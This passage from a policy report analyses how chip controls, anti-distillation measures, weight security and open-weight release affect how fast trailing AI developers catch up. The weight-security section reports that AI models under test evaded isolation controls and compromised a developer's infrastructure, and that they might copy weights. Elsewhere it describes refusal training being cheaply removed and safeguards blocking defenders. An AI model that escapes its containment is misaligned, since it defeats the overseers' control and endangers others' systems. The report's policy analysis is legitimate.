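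Z.ai's next flagship model, GLM-5.5, has already missed its planned November release. One of the sources in The Business Times blamed the delay partly on American companies' measures against distillation, and said the chip rule could push the release into 2027. With both in effect at once, it will be hard to tell how much each contributes to the delay. The newspaper also reported that Asian data centers were looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones. If they succeed, the rule will widen the compute gap by shifting capacity from Chinese companies to American ones.

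### Whether scarcity makes developers more efficient

Critics of chip controls argue that a shortage forces developers to find better methods, so the controls partly defeat their own purpose. The usual example is DeepSeek-V3, which matched Llama 3.1-405B with about a tenth of the compute. Sanderson and colleagues point out that DeepSeek trained it on H800s, a weaker chip than the H100s Meta used. More recently, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets the model match others three or four times as large.

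These cases show that developers with few chips can be very efficient, but they don't show that scarcity caused the efficiency. Comparing DeepSeek with Llama 3.1-405B also makes DeepSeek look better, because Llama has a reputation for heavy use of compute. And people remember DeepSeek because it succeeded. Many other companies and universities have had even fewer chips without producing anything comparable, which suggests that a shortage alone is not enough.

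Most of what made DeepSeek efficient was developed elsewhere. The Transformer, for example, came from Google, which had plenty of chips. Of the 17 innovations that Barnett catalogued for DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek developed five. He thinks even that share is probably too high, because companies tend to cite their own work.

A shortage helps a developer overall only if the extra efficiency outweighs the lost compute. A company that loses half of its chips would need methods twice as good as the ones it would otherwise have found, and it would have to keep those methods from its competitors. The affected companies' statements and actions suggest that they don't expect this. DeepSeek's chief executive said that money had never been the company's problem, and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Even after the efficiency gains of Kimi K3, Moonshot reportedly sought more of Nvidia's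 advanced Blackwell chips to build a significantly larger model (Chen, 2026, *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4*). Moonshot evidently treats efficiency as a reason to use more compute, as the leaders do.

Scarce compute probably affects the kind of method developers look for more than it affects their overall progress. Barnett considers it plausible that strict caps would push researchers towards innovations that take little compute to develop and are most useful in small systems, which this report calls catch-up gains. A control that slows a rival's frontier models could therefore let everyone reach existing capabilities with less compute, especially if the rival publishes its methods, as Chinese developers often do. Nobody has measured the size of this effect. It would matter most to a government that restricts chips to hold back a competing country and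 also worries about terrorists, because the same policy could slow the rival but slightly increase the risk from terrorists.

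## Controls on distillation, model access and released weights

Chip controls limit how much compute a trailing developer has. Other controls limit what it can get from another developer's model, by stopping it from training on the model's outputs, restricting who may use the model, or keeping the weights private. These controls mostly slow catch-up and have little effect on frontier gains, since a leading developer can still use its own models however it likes.

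### How developers try to prevent distillation

Terms of service that forbid customers from training competing models are easy to write, but they work only on customers who intend to obey them. A company that opens accounts under false names has already decided to break the terms, and one that buys transcripts of other people's conversations, as SenseTime allegedly did, may never have agreed to them.

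Checking customers' identities makes false accounts more expensive. OpenAI and Anthropic already require organizations to register before using the models that are best at exploiting security flaws, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Extending such checks to every customer would inconvenience millions of honest people, and shut out some who lack the right documents, to stop a small number of companies.

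Developers also look for suspicious patterns of use. The campaigns Anthropic described in February averaged roughly 670 exchanges per account. A programmer who uses Claude every day could easily send that many, so a single account may look normal. Developers have to find links between accounts, such as shared payment details or nearly identical questions.

The remaining option is to make the model's answers less useful for training, mainly by hiding its reasoning. Zhou (2026) explains in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that in October Anthropic also stopped customers from editing earlier turns in a conversation, which they could use to extract the reasoning. Hiding the reasoning makes it harder for honest customers to check how the model reached its answer.

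Developers could catch more distillation campaigns by sharing information, because a reseller banned by one company can move to another. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* reports that American developers share some information through an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, but hold back because they aren't sure what antitrust law lets competitors exchange. The article recommends official guidance like regulators' 2014 statement on sharing cybersecurity information.

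### What the US government has done

No American law deals specifically with distillation yet. The main official action is a White House memorandum of April 23, in which science adviser Michael Kratsios accused entities based mainly in China of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The memorandum imposed no penalties, but it committed the administration to sharing information with developers, helping them build defenses, and exploring ways to hold foreign companies accountable.

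The main proposal is the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, which Representative Bill Huizenga introduced in the House on April 15. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 43–0 a week later, according to IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*. As introduced, the bill defines a "model extraction attack" as the unauthorized use of a closed American model to build or improve another model. The user must also have evaded access controls, used false credentials, or broken terms that forbid such training. Officials could infer that the user meant to build or improve another model from evidence such as the number of questions, coordination between accounts, and whether the activity matched another model's development schedule.

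The government would have 180 days to identify the attackers and the resellers supplying their accounts. It would publish a list of attackers and consider adding offenders to the Commerce Department's Entity List of foreign organizations that face special export restrictions. The president could also freeze their American assets.

The bill targets foreigners, so it wouldn't cover xAI's partial distillation of OpenAI's models but could cover a European university that broke an American company's terms. *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law* (Maldonado, 2026) supports the bill but calls for changes so that it doesn't discourage legitimate research. The bill requires a decision on the Entity List only for attacks that happen after the government completes its first assessment, so the campaigns of 2026 wouldn't trigger that decision, though they could still lead to sanctions.

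Huizenga later offered the same text as an amendment to a larger bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, 2026). The proposal still wasn't law in mid-November, when Hansen urged the government to pass it (*The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, 2026). Other proposals in Congress include a package of four Senate bills from August (IANS, *US senators target China tech loopholes*, 2026) and a narrower bill from October (Johnson, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, 2026).

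| Measure | Status | What it does or would do |
|---|---|---|
| White House memorandum, April | Issued | Directs agencies to share information and explore penalties |
| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act | Approved by a House committee, not law in mid-November | Identify attackers publicly and authorize sanctions |
| Four Senate bills, August | Introduced | Tighten export controls, track Chinese AI and counter espionage |
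| Bill on federal guidance, October | Proposed | Have a federal standards agency (NIST) write guidance on distillation |
| Entity List additions over distillation | None by mid-October, according to Zhou | Restrict exports to the companies involved |

The US government can punish distillation under existing law. In March, IAPS recommended that it consider using the Entity List and a 2022 law on the theft of American intellectual property. But penalties would also affect American companies. Just Security notes that cloud providers would have to screen their customers more carefully, and that full sanctions would raise hard questions for companies that have built products on Chinese open-weight models.

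Being on the Entity List doesn't necessarily stop a developer either. Z.ai was already on the list when it released GLM-5.3, as the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) notes in a joint report with the House's select committee on China. The restrictions may still have slowed Z.ai's progress.

### How long a perfect ban would delay followers

In the April memorandum, Kratsios conceded that models built through unauthorized distillation "do not replicate the full performance of the original", Asia Times reported. This fits Epoch AI's tentative conclusion that distillation cuts the compute a follower needs for broad abilities severalfold, but probably not tenfold.

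Suppose that distilling from closed models divides the compute a follower needs by s, and that a ban stops it completely. By the earlier formula for a follower's lag, the ban adds

extra lag in years = ln s ÷ (ln r + ln g)

where r is the yearly catch-up gain without distillation and g is the yearly growth in the follower's compute. With r at 9×, as before, the extra lag is:

| Compute saving from distillation (s) | Follower's compute stays constant | Follower's compute grows fourfold a year |
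|---|---|---|
| 2× | 4 months | 2 months |
| 4× | 8 months | 5 months |
| 10× | 13 months | 8 months |
| 100× (some narrow skills) | 25 months | 15 months |

A delay of five to eight months would be valuable, since it is about as long as the current gap. But the table's estimates apply only if a follower cut off from Claude and GPT has no other teacher. In practice, it could use an open-weight model, or generate many answers with its own model and keep the good ones. If those substitutes reduced the compute needed threefold instead of fourfold, a fully effective ban would delay a follower with constant compute by only about seven weeks.

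The ban also sets the follower back only once, and the follower then improves at its old pace, slightly further behind. To maintain the delay, the government has to keep enforcing the ban against companies with a growing incentive to evade it.

The ban on distillation would help most with narrow skills, where distillation saves the most compute, but enforcement is also weakest there. Early experiments with ChatGPT showed that a student model can learn a narrow skill from only a few thousand answers, and 6,000 exchanges are much harder to detect than 151 million.

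Distilled abilities can also spread between trailing developers. If one company distills Claude and publishes the resulting model's weights, other companies can learn from those weights without contacting Anthropic. Just Security cites an analysis that found this happening among Chinese developers. Penalties aimed at named companies can't easily stop this spread.

### Keeping the strongest models for selected users

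A developer can prevent trailing developers from distilling its strongest model at all by selling it only to selected customers or using it only internally. The table above gives a rough upper limit on how much losing the ability to distill would delay them, though secrecy may add a little more delay by hiding what is possible. The leader can still use the model for its own research, so its lead may grow.

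Restrictions on model access have been brief so far. After Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected users, trailing developers waited nine weeks for a public model of roughly the same strength, Claude Fable 5, to use as a teacher for distillation.

Restrictions mostly shut out people who aren't trying to copy the model. In July, OpenAI's models broke into some of Hugging Face's systems during a test. When Hugging Face investigated, safeguards on leading American models blocked its requests for help, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Hugging Face used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 instead. Someone analyzing an attack often asks the same questions as someone planning one, so a safeguard that reliably stops attackers will sometimes stop defenders too.

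Countries without a leading developer face a similar problem. Britain has an institute that tests the strongest models. But a government without such an arrangement depends on a foreign company to decide who gets access, while its banks and hospitals still face attackers who use open-weight models. In late September and early October, an attacker breached several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. According to public reports that the House committees cite, the attacker used a Chinese security-testing tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

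Restrictions also prevent outside researchers from checking what a company says about its model. A developer can reduce these problems by letting vetted researchers and foreign security agencies use the model on servers it monitors. The developer keeps control of the weights and can watch for anyone collecting the model's answers to train another model.

### Protecting weights from theft

Someone who steals a model's weights gets the finished model without paying to train it. The thief can remove its safeguards, run it without monitoring, and train other models on the probabilities it assigns to every possible next token, which customers of a closed model never see in full. The thief's lag behind the leader falls to the time the theft takes, however much more compute the leader has. A thief can also take a model that the developer has never released.

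Developers can cap how fast data leaves the servers that hold a large model's weights, which gives a security team time to notice if someone is copying them. Copying the 1,400 gigabytes of a model like Kimi K3 takes about 19 minutes at 10 gigabits a second, but 13 days at 10 megabits a second. Developers can also encrypt the weights and limit how many employees can copy them.

Developers need security that holds up against the AI systems they are testing, as well as against hackers and dishonest employees. In the July incident, OpenAI's models got around controls meant to isolate them from the internet and compromised part of the company's research infrastructure. A model with those abilities might also be able to copy weights.

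Weight security slows catch-up for spies and criminals, who are the least likely to obey any other rule. It doesn't take anything away from defenders, researchers or smaller countries. The developer bears most of the burden, because security is expensive and makes research less convenient. A company in a close race may spend too little on it, which is a good reason for governments to require it. But even perfect security can't stop followers from independently developing an equally capable model or publishing its weights.

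### Why released weights can't be recalled

A developer that publishes a model's weights permanently loses control over how people use the model, as AISI points out. Before release, the developer can train the model to refuse harmful requests, but anyone with the weights can often reverse that training easily. The House committees put the cost of removing GLM-5.3's safeguards at a few thousand dollars in computing.

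Sometimes an attacker doesn't have to remove a model's safeguards. In its July tests, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests about hacking but never refused any of ten tasks that involved building an exploit.

Copies of released weights spread quickly. The page *GLM-5.3* on the model-sharing site Hugging Face lists over 410,000 downloads of the model in one month and 37 compressed versions. If Z.ai deleted the page, most of those copies would still exist.

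Downloading published weights is the fastest way for trailing developers to catch up, which lets them use a model without paying to train it. They can also distill from the model and study its design. Leading developers benefit too, but usually less, because their own models are better.

### The debate over open weights in summer 2026

*How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026) says that the release of Kimi K3 in July brought back a year of unresolved policy debate in a single news cycle. The administration had already considered adding Chinese developers to the Entity List, according to an Axios report quoted in Interconnects. It had also considered an executive order that would let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. The Commerce Department had also circulated draft rules on Chinese open models.

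In September, Mozilla's chief technology officer wrote that Washington had debated a ban and decided against it. Zhou describes the resulting policy as a mix of technical defenses, bans on government purchases and support for American open models. The House committees made similar recommendations in November, including building an American alternative and finding out which models American organizations are running. The second is difficult because a company can download a Chinese model, adapt it, rename it and build it into a product without disclosing its origin.

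The government could forbid American developers from publishing weights, or American companies from using Chinese models, but neither rule would remove copies in other countries. Lambert argues in Interconnects that restrictions would leave foreign attackers with strong open models while American defenders had only guarded ones. This is a good objection to a ban on using Chinese models, but a weaker one to a limit on publishing a model well ahead of every existing open one, since attackers wouldn't already have an equivalent.

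An American rule on publishing weights would currently do little to stop the strongest open releases, because they come from China. In July, Xi Jinping publicly committed China's AI industry to open source, and Alibaba announced an open-weight model with 2.4 trillion parameters. This could change, as Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models, according to the House committees. If it imposed such restrictions, American developers might again publish the strongest open models, and American rules would matter much more.

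### What Z.ai and Moonshot held back

Some trailing developers have themselves begun to restrict access to dangerous abilities. When Z.ai introduced GLM-5.3 on August 14, it withheld the weights, saying that the model's hacking ability had grown faster than expected. However, Axios reports that Z.ai had specifically trained the model to find security flaws. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks, Z.ai reported a score of 54.4, up from 24.4 for GLM-5.2. All of the improvement came from later training on the same base model, so a policy of monitoring only for large new pre-training runs would have missed it.

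Z.ai published the weights on August 28 (Cornelißen, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). A researcher at the consultancy Concordia AI knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese developer had publicly delayed releasing weights for safety reasons (quoted in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence*, 2026).

Two weeks is short compared with the months that defenders need, so the main value of the delay was probably the precedent. Z.ai also added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and trained the model to refuse malicious tasks. Someone who downloads the weights can skip the screening and monitoring and reverse the refusal training. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that in Irregular's later tests, GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multistage attacks at least once, the best result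 Irregular had recorded for an open model.

Moonshot tried to weaken Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability before releasing its weights by removing cyberattack material from its training. Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, compared with 33% for its predecessor. The model failed twice as many tasks as a result, but kept about five-sixths of its gain over the older model.

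One likely reason is that hacking relies heavily on ordinary programming skill. A model that can find and fix a bug in a large program already knows much of what it needs to exploit one. Removing more of that knowledge would probably make the model worse at legitimate work, including security work. Moonshot markets its models mainly for their coding ability.

Still, removing training material has an advantage over teaching a model to refuse. A model that refuses still has the skill, and someone may unlock it, while a model that never learned the skill needs new training to acquire it. That training may be cheap for a skilled team, but it is a greater obstacle for a novice. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, considers Moonshot's account of the reduction unusually frank for a product launch. Each company's measure delays or weakens one dangerous skill in one model, and another developer can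 release a model without the same limits, so neither measure slows catch-up in general.

### The case for open release

One of the strongest arguments for open weights is that competition pushes prices down. Mozilla calculates that the lowest price of a model as good as GPT-4 fell about 60-fold in 45 months, or roughly threefold a year, though closed models also contributed to the drop. Mozilla's technology chief told Axios that for many routine tasks, cheaper models can cost up to 50 times less than the best ones.

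Open models may also slow the frontier. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but personally supports open models, calls them "inherently decelerationist", and Lambert agrees in Interconnects. Cheap alternatives reduce the profits that leading developers can reinvest and make it harder for them to raise money. If Lambert and Ball are right, open release speeds up catch-up while slowing frontier gains. The effect on the frontier must be modest so far, since the leaders' training budgets have kept growing quickly.

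Researchers need weights for some safety work, such as studying what happens inside a model, which a team at AISI does. Open weights also give users independence, because a supplier can't change or withdraw a model they have already downloaded, although this also makes a dangerous model hard to contain. Mozilla gives the example of a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market.

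The House committees reply that companies can end up depending on Chinese developers instead of American ones. Some newer licenses require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and switching models can take months of work. The risk of dependence is a reason to want several suppliers of open models, but a ban would make that less likely.

Most of these benefits don't require the newest and most dangerous models. A Māori speech model can work without the ability to write browser exploits, and a business that uses AI to summarize documents loses little by waiting a few months. Even Lambert, who opposes broad restrictions, thinks it is much safer for the best models to stay closed for several months before similar open ones appear. There are therefore strong arguments against a general ban on open weights and for delaying the release of a model that would give the public a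 serious new ability to cause harm.

### What cooperation with followers can do

Restrictions can delay a follower, but they can't determine what it does once it catches up. Z.ai chose to wait two weeks before publishing GLM-5.3, and Moonshot chose to remove hacking material from its training data. The United States had no direct way to force either decision. If leading developers and governments want longer delays or stronger safeguards, they will probably need the followers' agreement.

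An agreed delay in releasing weights also doesn't shrink when methods improve faster. If distillation cuts the compute a follower needs fourfold and the follower's compute is constant, a fully effective ban on distillation delays it by about eight months when other catch-up gains are 9× a year, but by less than six months when they are 20×. A promise to hold back dangerous weights for three months adds three months at either rate.

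The two sides could start with security flaws. Z.ai says its models have found more than 2,400, including some in Linux and other widely used software, and that over 1,000 of the total are critical or high in severity. Repairs to that software benefit both American and Chinese developers, who could agree to finish urgent ones before publishing a model that can find the same flaws. They could also share tests for dangerous abilities and ways of removing harmful training material. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions much more often than American models did, which is a specific weakness they could work on.

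Sharing safety tools has risks. A good test of whether a model can build a weapon may help someone train it to do so, and methods for making a model more reliable can also make it more capable. Leaders would have to share these tools without giving away the methods behind their lead. They would also need a way to check that followers had kept their promises. Even then, one developer that refused to take part could end the delay for everyone by publishing an equally dangerous model.

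The threat of penalties could help secure an agreement with Chinese developers. Just Security points out that because the proposed sanctions are optional, the government could hold off if the developers stopped their distillation campaigns and made commitments it could verify. The agreement could also include safety testing or a delay before publishing dangerous weights. But if the government imposes every available penalty first, it has less left to offer, and it may make it harder for its own companies to share safety tools with the developers most likely to publish the next dangerous model.
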